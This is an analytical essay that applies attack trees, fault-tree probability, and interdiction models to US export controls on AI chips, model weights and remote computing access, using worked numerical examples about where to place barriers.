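# Sequential barriers and alternative routes in attack-tree models of AI export controls

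## Attack trees, fault trees and the controls on AI

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an adversary's goal into sub-goals and smaller steps, so that an analyst can see which combinations of steps would be enough to reach it. Security engineers draw attack trees for computer systems and buildings. The method also suits export controls on artificial intelligence, where an adversary may face several barriers on one route or have a choice of routes. A company that wants to ship a powerful AI chip to China needs a licence from one office and then has to clear customs at the border, so anyone moving the chip illegally has to get past both barriers. Renting chips from a cloud company abroad is an alternative route to buying them, and a buyer who fails to buy chips can rent them without going through licensing or customs.

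Many firms already build and run advanced AI systems on rented clusters of chips that they never import, as Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

In this section, a route is a complete set of steps for reaching the goal, and a barrier is a control that an adversary must get past on a given route. Barriers are in series when an adversary must get past all of them on the same route, and routes are in parallel when any one of them leads to the goal.

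### Opening a safe

Bruce Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999) is the standard introduction to attack trees. It uses the example of a thief who wants to open a safe. The open safe is the goal and sits at the top of the diagram. Below it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These four branches meet at an OR gate, which means that the thief needs only one of them to succeed.

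Learning the combination splits into further branches, since the thief can find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which works only if the thief is listening and the owner says the combination aloud. These two conditions meet at an AND gate, which is satisfied only if every branch below it succeeds.

Schneier then marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible and works upwards. With the marks he chose, which are only illustrative, two routes survive: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. A defender who stops the bribe and leaves the cutting torch alone still has a safe that thieves can open. Cutting and bribing together make up what is called a cut: a set of steps which, if all are blocked, leaves no route open. (Engineers who work on accidents use the similar phrase "cut set" for nearly the reverse, a set of failures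 that together bring a system down. That corresponds to a route.)

The marks can also be prices. Among attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest in Schneier's tree is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at $20,000. Suppose the defender pays that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs $60,000, because the thief hires thugs to make threats instead. The pay rise makes bribery $60,000 more expensive but adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe. The numbers are invented, but anyone who proposes to tighten a single export control has to account for the same gap.

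A common step is one that several or all routes share, so one control there affects all of those routes. Every way into the safe ends with somebody standing in front of it, a step that Schneier's diagram leaves out, so a guard at the door of the room would hinder both the lock-picker and the bribed insider. For AI chips, manufacturing is a common step. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200, one of the Nvidia processors at the centre of the export dispute, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Anyone who buys, smuggles or rents an H200 therefore depends on TSMC.

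Shared steps are awkward to show in an attack tree, because each branch needs its own copy. An attack graph, a network of states and actions in which several routes can run through the same point, avoids this repetition. For example, a company can use the same skilled engineering team on chips it owns or chips it rents, and a tree would have to show that team twice.

Fault trees are older than attack trees. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s to study how the launch controls of the Minuteman missile might fail, and nuclear engineers later used them to trace which combinations of broken parts and human errors could cause a reactor accident. Attack trees keep the gates and the upward reasoning but replace chance failures with the deliberate actions of an adversary.

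The accuracy of any such diagram depends on how complete its list of branches is. Schneier advises analysts to give a finished tree to someone else, who will think of attacks they missed, and to repeat this over months if necessary. Omitting a step under an AND gate makes the goal look easier to reach than it is, while omitting a branch under an OR gate makes it look harder, which is the worse mistake for someone designing controls.

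### What the controls cover

The United States writes most of the relevant rules, mostly through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. US measures concern chips, remote access to chips, the equipment and memory used in making chips, the weights of trained models, data, and people. As of December 2026, their legal force varies widely.

**Chips.** Training and running large AI models takes thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia. US rules measure a chip's computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000. Researchers who estimate national stocks of chips more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power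 of one H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. The unit ignores memory, so the H200 also counts as one H100e, even though it has more and faster memory, which helps with many AI tasks.

The first broad controls date from October 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Since January 2026 the agency has considered applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips are below 21,000 TPP and under a set limit on memory bandwidth. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's flagship Blackwell processors, still face a presumption of denial. The conditions that the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches to the case-by-case review are a good example of barriers in series. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders,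 an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers.

In practice, few chips reach China by this route. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but gave no reason. Congress may restrict sales further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. One would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. The bills were not yet law in early December.

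Chips can also reach a prohibited buyer through a permitted one, a practice usually called diversion. It is illegal if the chip needed a licence that nobody obtained, and it is a separate route from licensed purchase.

**Remote access** means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. For years the US government treated it as outside export control. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

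**Chipmaking equipment and memory.** A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, but it needs precision machinery that only a handful of firms produce. The October 2022 rules put some of this equipment under licence. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a later rule published in the Federal Register, extended US jurisdiction over equipment made abroad. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data, has its own entry on the US control list, but the new remote-access licence does not apply to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

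**Model weights.** Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of learned numbers that is enough to run the model on suitable hardware. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. They still need chips, so an AND gate joins weights and hardware in the attack tree, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights are unpublished. It never enforced the control and formally removed it in November 2026. No US export control now applies specifically to model weights. Stealing them is still a crime under ordinary laws on hacking and trade secrets, and anyone may download the weights that developers publish.

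**Data.** US export law has no general control on the text, images and code that developers use for training. The nearest equivalent is a Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, that restricts bulk transfers of Americans' health, genetic, financial and location data to China and a few other countries, mainly to counter espionage. In distillation, a developer transfers abilities from a stronger model by training another model on its outputs. The developer needs some chips of its own, but not the stronger model's weights or the chips used to train it. Leading US companies' terms of service forbid competitors to do this, so distillation is more a matter of contract and account security than of export law.

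Know-how moves with people, and export controls restrict that movement only narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rules restrict certain activities of "U.S. persons", chiefly by requiring them to obtain a licence before they help to produce advanced chips at Chinese plants. US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Neither provision ordinarily stops an AI researcher from leaving an American laboratory for a Chinese one, though employment contracts and trade-secret law limit what the researcher may take along.

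### Whose tree it is

Different parts of an attack tree matter for different attackers, even if the diagram is the same. Schneier's examples include organised criminals, who can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, and bored graduate students testing a system's security, who will seldom resort to bribery or blackmail.

In most of the literature on AI export controls, the adversary is a Chinese company or the Chinese state, and its goal is to train or run models close to the best American ones. The rules also cover other embargoed countries, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they take into account where a company is headquartered as well as where it is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a firm with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips even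 if the firm itself is in a third country.

The attack tree for a criminal group would be different. A group that wants a capable model for fraud or extortion does not need to train one or obtain thousands of chips. Published weights on a small rented machine or a stolen customer account might be enough. The licence thresholds for chips and data centres would hardly affect such a group, and the security of accounts and weights would matter much more.

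Even "China" covers more than one attacker. Chinese internet companies want American chips and have obtained some under licence. AsiaOne reports that their government, which hopes to reduce dependence on US technology, has restricted imports of the H200 while demand for computing power grows. A tree drawn for one of those companies therefore needs Beijing's import approval as a further barrier on the purchase route, after the American licence and the laboratory test, while a tree drawn for the Chinese state does not.

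## How protection combines within a route and across routes

To calculate a value for an attack tree, an analyst needs one rule for AND gates and another for OR gates. Under Schneier's rules for cost, an AND gate costs the sum of its branches, and an OR gate costs as much as its cheapest branch. Other measures need other rules, so the same extra control can look valuable on one measure and nearly worthless on another.

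### Rules for four measures

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formalizes Schneier's method mathematically. In the paper, a tree represents a list of routes, each of which is a collection of lowest-level steps. For example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch represents six routes, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window. The analyst gives each step a value, combines the values within each route using one operation, and then combines the resulting route values using another.

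Four measures are useful for export controls:

| Measure | Barriers in series on one route | Routes in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Multiply | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, if the adversary tries every route |
| Cost | Add | Take the cheapest route |
| Time | Add, if the steps cannot overlap | Take the fastest route |
| Capacity | Take the smallest | Add |

Under the parallel rule for probability, an adversary who tries several routes misses the goal only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, and the chance that at least one works is 1 minus that product. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, derives the same formula for a system that fails if any one of several critical parts breaks.

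The times of the steps on a route add up, as their costs do, only if each step has to wait for the one before. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list two versions of the time measure. One adds up the times of the steps, and the other, for steps that run in parallel, uses the time of the slowest. Suppose a licence takes six months and a laboratory test takes two. If the exporter can send samples only after the licence arrives, the route takes eight months. If the test can run while the licence is pending, the route takes six. Real routes mix the two cases, which is why *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) uses a third kind of gate for steps that have to happen in order.

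A route's capacity is the number of chips, or the amount of computing power, that it can deliver in a given period. If a buyer can order 10,000 chips a year but ship only 3,000, the route's capacity is 3,000 chips a year. Lowering the order limit to 5,000 would not reduce that capacity, because shipping would still be the tighter limit.

Some barriers stop a share of the traffic instead of capping it. If customs seizes one shipment in five, the analyst has to multiply the amount that reaches the border by four fifths to find how much gets through.

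### When the easiest route is the right summary

When protection is measured by the adversary's cost, a set of controls is only as strong as the cheapest route around it, as long as the adversary needs to succeed only once and every step works when the adversary pays for it. Schneier's example of opening a safe meets both conditions.

But steps do fail, and the adversary usually pays for the failures too. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) explicitly assumes that an attacker bears the cost of a step whether or not it works. Suppose an attempt on one route costs $100,000 and succeeds 0.8% of the time, while an attempt on another costs $1 million and succeeds 40% of the time. An adversary who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds will spend an average of $12.5 million on the first route and $2.5 million on the second, so the second route is easier despite its higher cost per attempt.

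Much of the attack-tree literature also uses the easiest route to calculate the probability of success. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can look for it in a notebook, with a 0.07 chance of success, or attack the encryption in two steps, with a 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 chance. Taking the likelier of the two gives 0.07. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies the same measure to recorded cyberattack campaigns, calls this a worst case because it assumes an attacker who knows the whole tree and every probability in it. However, it is the worst case only if the attacker makes a single attempt. A thief who tries both routes succeeds with probability 0.079.

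That gap is small because one route is much more likely to succeed than the others. It is large when several routes are about equally likely to succeed. An adversary who tries four independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding on at least one, but a defender who considered only the easiest route would estimate 40%.

Uncertain completion times combine in a similar way. Suppose each of two routes independently takes either one month or nine, with equal odds. Either route alone takes five months on average. An adversary who starts both at once needs only one to finish, which takes three months on average.

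The easiest-route rule is wrong for quantities, because supplies from different routes add up. If one route can deliver 3,000 chips a year and another 2,000, the adversary can get 5,000. An adversary who needs 4,000 chips in a year for a training cluster can get them only by using both routes. Closing the larger route still leaves 2,000 a year, which may be enough to run a finished model but too few to train a new one.

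### Two routes with numbers

Assume for now that all barriers and routes are independent, and take some invented numbers. Route A has three barriers, and the adversary passes each with probability 0.2, so the probability of getting through the whole route is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Route B has a single barrier, which the adversary passes with probability 0.4. An adversary who tries both routes gets through at least one with probability 1 − (0.992 × 0.6), or about 0.405.

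Now the defender can afford one more barrier, which the adversary would pass half the time.

| Controls | Route A | Route B | At least one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.405 |
| Extra barrier on A | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.402 |
| Extra barrier on B | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.206 |
| A closed completely | 0 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| B closed completely | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |

The barrier halves the chance of success on whichever route it is added to. Adding it to A lowers the adversary's overall chance of success by less than a quarter of a percentage point, while adding it to B lowers it by almost 20 points. Even closing A completely would do far less than adding one mediocre barrier to B. An agency responsible only for route A could truthfully report that it had halved the success rate there, even though the adversary's overall chance of success had barely changed.

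The table assumes that the adversary tries both routes regardless of where the new barrier goes. Whether trying both is worthwhile depends on what attempts cost. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, criticise an earlier method in which the attacker picks exactly one branch at every OR gate. In their example, the attacker must complete step C and either step A or step B. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 1,100 in expenses and expected penalties, and reaching the goal is worth 10,000. An attacker who tries only one of the alternatives succeeds with probability 0.64 and has an expected gain of 4,200 after costs. Trying both raises the probability to 0.768 and the expected gain to 4,380. They prove that their method, which lets the attacker try more than one alternative, never gives a lower expected gain than the earlier one.

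By the same reasoning, if the goal is worth $100 million to the adversary, they will add route A to route B only if an attempt on A costs less than $480,000, because A raises the chance of success by 0.0048. An adversary who can wait has more reason to use A, because they can try B first and pay for A only if B fails. At that point, A's 0.008 chance of success is worth $800,000. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* mentions such one-by-one attempts as a possible extension, but in its main calculation the attacker starts every step at once and pays in advance.

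### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying 0.2 by itself three times is correct only if 0.2 is the right figure at each barrier for an adversary who has already passed the ones before it. The general rule is:

P(pass all three) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × P(pass 3, given 1 and 2)

If the barriers are independent, passing the first doesn't change the chance of passing the second, so the conditional probabilities equal the ordinary ones. Otherwise, multiplying the ordinary probabilities can give a result that is too high or too low. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with playing cards. The chance of drawing at least one ace in two cards is 0.149, and so is the chance of drawing at least one king. Multiplying the two gives 0.022, but the actual chance of drawing an ace and a king is 0.012, because an ace uses up one of the two draws. Similarly, suspicions at the licensing office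 can lead customs to search more carefully, which makes an adversary who narrowly passed the first barrier less likely to pass the second.

With trade controls, the more worrying error is to underestimate the chance that an adversary passes every barrier. The first barrier mostly stops weaker adversaries, so those who reach the second are more capable on average. Suppose one adversary in ten is highly capable and passes any of route A's barriers with probability 0.92, while the other nine pass each barrier with probability 0.12. Averaged over all ten, the pass rate at every barrier is still 0.2. But among those who pass the first barrier, the pass rate at the second is 0.49, and among those who pass both, the rate at the third is 0.81. The chance of passing all three is about 0.079, roughly ten times the 0.008 obtained by multiplying the average rates.

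At the extreme, the same fifth of adversaries passes all three of route A's barriers. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes this limit for an AND gate with two events. If the second always happens when the first does, the chance of both is the chance of the first. Route A's three barriers would then stop no more adversaries than one, and its success rate would be 0.2 instead of 0.008. With route B's success rate still at 0.4, the adversary's overall chance of success would rise from 0.405 to 0.52.

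A defender who tests each barrier separately on the same sample of attempts gets three rates of 0.2, and multiplying them is a mistake. Counting only the attempts that reached the third barrier gives a conditional rate, which the defender can safely multiply. In practice such counts are hard to get because nobody records the attempts that succeeded.

Reactor engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant, so that instruments meant to back each other up all fail at once. They recommend labelling each component by attributes such as manufacturer, location and operator, and then looking for combinations of failures in which every component has the same label. For a chip route, the labels might be the country where a check takes place, the agency that performs it and the document it relies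 on. One false customer declaration may defeat three checks that all depend on it, even though a diagram would show them as three barriers.

### Repeated attempts

An adversary who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the parallel rule applied to n attempts on the same route.

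If a route has three independent barriers and the adversary passes each one 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 2.7% chance of success. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 75%. Route A is much harder than route B, but 64 attempts on route A give a slightly better chance of at least one success than a single attempt on route B.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone stealing model weights needs only one copy, so the relevant figure is the 75% chance of at least one success. Someone shipping chips needs volume. Fifty shipments with a 0.027 chance each of getting through will deliver 1.35 shipments on average. At least one will probably get through, but a defender who stops 48 or 49 of them has still done well.

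The assumption that attempts are independent is again doubtful, because the 0.027 may reflect uncertainty about whether the method works at all rather than chance variation between attempts. If there is a 2.7% chance that the method always works and a 97.3% chance that it never works, 50 attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one. Adversaries and defenders also learn from failed attempts, which can raise or lower the chance that later ones succeed.

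A failed attempt may also prevent further ones. Suppose each failure carries a 10% risk of an arrest or a blacklisting that stops the adversary for good. The chance of success within 50 attempts then falls from 75% to about 22%, although the barriers are no harder to pass. Punishing failed attempts can therefore do more than adding another barrier against an adversary who relies on repeated attempts, though it does little against one who needs only one try.

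### Steps that routes share

All these rules work upwards through a tree, and they can give the wrong answer when a step appears in more than one place. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which the attacker has to complete two sub-goals. Step a or step b achieves the first, and step b or step c achieves the second. Steps a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4 respectively. Working upwards, the analyst picks b for each sub-goal and counts its cost twice, for a total of 4. The attacker performs b only once, so the correct total is 2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that no method can be fast on every diagram with shared steps, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. For some measures, the simple upward calculation still works even with shared steps.

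Probability calculations go wrong in a different way, when the analyst counts one shared barrier as two. Suppose two independent routes each have a 0.4 chance of success, and the defender adds a barrier that the adversary passes half the time. If the barrier is on a common step before the routes divide, the adversary's chance is 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.32. An analyst who lists the routes separately and applies the barrier to each gets 0.36, which assumes that an adversary stopped at the barrier on one route can try it again on the other. Which figure is right depends on whether the defender has built one barrier or two. At these odds, a single barrier on the common step protects better than separate barriers on both routes.

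Mauw and Oostdijk give a condition that identifies measures with this weakness. Combining a step x with a choice between y and z must give the same value as choosing between "x with y" and "x with z". Cost meets this condition, since adding 5 to the lower of 2 and 3 gives 7, and so does taking the lower of 5 + 2 and 5 + 3. Capacity does not meet it, because calculating each route separately can count the same supply twice. If a factory can supply a total of 5,000 chips to two smuggling routes that can carry 4,000 each, 5,000 chips arrive, but adding the separate results for the two routes gives 8,000.

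The same pair of operations can also be interpreted as the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose both routes depend on the same factory, which costs $5 million to block, while blocking each route separately costs $4 million. The cheapest complete defence is to block the factory for $5 million. A defender who chose the cheaper block for each route would spend $8 million.

The number of chips getting through and the probability that an adversary succeeds by at least one route do not satisfy Mauw and Oostdijk's condition, although they thought that all reasonable measures met in practice would. Later theorists have widened the framework. *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024) includes the total probability of a successful attack, which earlier schemes had left out, and *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) covers the matching quantity for fault trees,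 the probability that the system fails. For a small tree, the practical remedy is to write each shared step once and calculate the outcome both if the adversary passes it and if they do not.

### Cut sets and the importance of a barrier

Engineers usually want to know how likely a system is to fail, which combinations of component failures would cause it to fail, and which component to improve first.

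In the two-route example, the fault tree of the controls has "the adversary reaches the goal" at the top and the failures of the individual barriers, A1, A2, A3 and B1, at the bottom. Engineers call a smallest combination of failures that causes the top event a minimal cut set. The example has two, {A1, A2, A3} and {B1}, one for each route. A minimal path set, as Vesely and colleagues define it, is a smallest set of components that guarantees safety if none of them fails. They find these sets by swapping the AND and OR gates. The example has three, {A1, B1}, {A2, B1} and {A3, B1}, which are cuts in the attack-tree sense. B1 belongs to all of them, so if it cannot hold, improving the controls on route A will not close off the goal.

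Even listing the sets by size is useful. If every component fails one time in a thousand, a set of one fails one time in a thousand and a set of two fails one time in a million. Designers of hazardous plants often require that no single failure can bring down the system, and the example breaks that rule at B1. Counting barriers gives only a rough ranking, since three weak barriers can protect less than one good one. Large trees also have too many sets to read through. Vesely and colleagues mention one with 299 basic events and more than 64 million minimal cut sets.

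An importance measure assigns a number to each component. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, by Andrews and Lunt, lists two measures for components, Birnbaum's measure and the Fussell-Vesely measure. Birnbaum's measure for a barrier is the probability that the adversary succeeds if the barrier is certain to fail, minus the probability that they succeed if it is certain to hold.

The adversary's probability of success is 1 if B1 is certain to fail and 0.008 if it is certain to hold, so B1's Birnbaum importance is 0.992. If A1 is certain to fail, the adversary passes the other two barriers on route A with probability 0.04, which gives a 0.424 probability of success across both routes. If A1 is certain to hold, only route B is left, and the probability is 0.4. The importance of A1 is therefore 0.024, and A2 and A3 have the same importance. Lowering the adversary's chance of passing B1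 by one percentage point reduces the overall probability of success about 41 times as much as lowering it by one point at A1.

The measure also reproduces the earlier results. Adding a barrier that stops half of those who get past B1 has the same effect as cutting B1's pass rate from 0.4 to 0.2. Multiplying this reduction of 0.2 by 0.992 gives 0.198, which matches the drop from 0.405 to 0.206 apart from rounding. On route A, the same barrier has the effect of cutting A1's pass rate from 0.2 to 0.1, and multiplying this reduction of 0.1 by 0.024 gives the earlier drop of 0.0024.

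Birnbaum's measure of a barrier's importance does not depend on how good that barrier currently is. If B1 improved until the adversary passed it only 1% of the time, its importance would still be 0.992, because it would still be the only effective barrier on its route. Vesely and colleagues describe a measure based on contributions, which divides the probability of the cut sets that contain a component by the total for all cut sets. By that measure, the same improvement would reduce B1's share from 98% to 56%. Birnbaum's measure is the better guide to which barriers a defender must not lose, while the contribution measure is better for finding which routes successful attacks take.

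The route that matters most changes as defences improve. If each new barrier halves the success rate of the route it is on, the defender should keep adding barriers to whichever route has the higher rate. If B starts at 0.4 and A at 0.008, the first six barriers go on B and the seventh goes on A. This calculation leaves out the cost of the barriers, and an adversary who notices the work on B may put more effort into A well before the seventh barrier.

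Nobody knows these probabilities precisely for real export controls. Vesely and colleagues accept order-of-magnitude estimates even for pumps and valves, and they recommend repeating a calculation with high and low values to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example, the extra barrier still helps more on B if the adversary's chance of passing each barrier on A doubles to 0.4 and the chance on B falls to 0.1. The answer changes if B is at 0.1 and the three barriers on A fail together, so that whoever passes one passes them all. With the chance of passing each barrier on A at its original 0.2, the chance of getting through all three is then also 0.2, and the extra barrier lowers the overall chance from 0.28 to 0.24 if it is placed on B, or to 0.19 if it is placed on A. A defender deciding where to put the next control may therefore learn more from finding out whether the existing barriers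 share a weakness than from a better estimate of how often each one fails.

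## Models of an adversary who chooses the route

A fault tree assigns a fixed probability to each failure. This is reasonable for a valve, which sticks about as often whether or not engineers reinforce the pump next to it. But a buyer of banned chips may switch routes if one gets harder, so the chance that anyone uses a given route depends on what the defender has done to all of them. Most of the useful mathematics for this problem comes from analysts of terrorism and smuggling, who have worked on it since at least the 1990s.

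### Threat scores and their critics

US agencies have often ranked terrorist targets by risk, calculated as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. For export controls, the formula would multiply the probability that an adversary tries a route, the probability that the route works, and the number of chips it delivers.

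In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among the three numbers, that its scores for separate targets do not add up to a total, and that it cannot show where spending on defense would reduce risk the most. A route with a high score carries a lot of risk, but there may be no cheap way to reduce it.

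Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that correlations between threat and vulnerability can even reverse the ranking of routes. Suppose enforcement on one route is lax half the time, and an adversary uses the route only then and always succeeds. An analyst who tests the route on random days will put both threat and vulnerability at 0.5 and multiply them to get 0.25, although the adversary succeeds half the time. Another route, with threat and vulnerability both constant at 0.6, scores 0.36 and so ranks as more dangerous, even though the adversary succeeds there less often.

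A worse problem arises if the adversary can read the ranking. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, where the defender is probably ready, and the bottom two, which probably won't work. He carries out the third instead, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might rely on the defender's judgement and try whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking correct, even a random one.

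Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans: plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. A defender who relies on a conventional risk assessment will expect plan B and put all the protection there. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will use A whenever B would fail. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the protection saves 576,000.

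The same figures give the expected deaths for attackers with more or less information:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | All protection on B | Protection split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the option with the least bad worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend. Here that means splitting the protection. They also see some comfort in the last row, because an attacker who knows everything makes no attempt when neither plan would work, which happens 28% of the time. But this is little comfort, because by their numbers that attacker succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who can find out nothing.

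Brown and Cox were criticising work by Ezell and colleagues, and Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take into account information that only the terrorists have. They also quoted an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises, which found that naive models relying mainly on past values came close to the target of 80% accuracy but missed every start and end of a conflict. Similarly, a forecast that next year's chip smugglers will use last year's routes would usually be right, but it would be wrong each time a route opened or closed.

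In *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk*, Taquechel and Lewis (2012) reply to Cox but keep the risk formula. They split threat into capability and intent, and calculate intent from what the attacker expects to gain after seeing the defences. They measure deterrence as the proportional fall in intent, then put the new value for intent back into the formula.

Making threat respond in this way can change which defence looks better. Suppose two routes deliver the same number of chips, the first works with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and the adversary will use whichever is likelier to work. The defender can either halve the first route's success rate or cut both rates by 30%. If the model keeps threat fixed on the first route, halving looks better because it lowers the adversary's chance of success to 0.25, while the broader cut lowers it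 only to 0.35. If threat responds, halving makes the adversary switch to the second route, which still works with probability 0.4, so the broader cut is better.

So the scores can still rank defences, but the ranking depends almost entirely on the model of the adversary's choice and very little on the multiplication. Some of Cox's criticisms also apply to this method, since Taquechel and Lewis take their estimates of capability, vulnerability and consequence from existing risk tools. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied both approaches to screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found it complex to judge directly how likely each attacker decision is, especially when the attacker adapts. Models of an intelligent adversary break that judgement into parts and show how risk shifts when the defence changes.

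### Raising the cost of the cheapest route

Cox favours models with two levels, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. Network interdiction applies this idea to routes. In the version that Israeli and Wood studied in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (2002), a network consists of points joined by links, and each link has a length, which can represent money, time or risk. The defender has a limited budget and chooses which links to lengthen. The adversary sees the result and takes the shortest path that remains. In symbols, the problem is

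max over x, min over y: Σ (cₖ + dₖxₖ) yₖ

where cₖ is the original cost of link k and dₖ is the extra cost that a control would impose there. The defender sets xₖ to 1 to put a control on the link and to 0 to leave it alone. The adversary sets yₖ to 1 for the links on the chosen path and to 0 for the rest. The adversary makes the sum as small as possible, and the defender chooses controls so that even this smallest sum is large.

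In a simple case, the adversary has three separate routes, which cost $10 million, $14 million and $20 million. The defender has $10 million to spend gradually, and each $1 million spent on a route adds $1 million to the adversary's cost there.

| How the defender spends $10 million | Route P | Route Q | Route R | Adversary pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 10 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| All on R | 10 | 14 | 30 | 10 |
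| All on Q | 10 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| All on P | 20 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Equal shares | 13.3 | 17.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| 7 on P, 3 on Q | 17 | 17 | 20 | 17 |

Spending only on Q or R does not raise the adversary's cost, because the adversary can still take P for $10 million. Spending on P raises that cost until P costs as much as Q. After that, the defender has to raise both together, so each further $1 million adds only half a million to what the adversary pays. Once both cost $20 million, the defender has to raise R as well, and each $1 million adds only a third of a million. The best plan therefore brings the cheapest routes to the same cost and spends nothing on the others, though the return falls as more routes have to be raised.

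Real controls tend to be all-or-nothing, since a government either requires a licence or does not. As a result, the best single control may not be part of the best pair. Suppose two routes cost $10 million each and share a step. A control on the shared step would add $2 million to both routes, while a control on the separate part of either route would add $6 million to that route alone. If the defender can impose only one control, the shared step is the best choice, and the adversary's cost rises to $12 million. If the defender can impose two, controlling the separate part of each route is best and raises the cost to $16 million. But if the defender has already controlled the shared step, adding a control to one route leaves the cost at $12 million, because the adversary takes the other route. Governments usually add export controls one at a time, so they can end up with the weaker pair without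 having made a bad choice at any point.

### The narrowest cut

An adversary who needs chips in quantity cares about the total that all routes together can deliver. Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) models this case. Each link has a capacity, the enemy sends as much as possible through the network, and the defender uses limited resources to block links and minimize that maximum.

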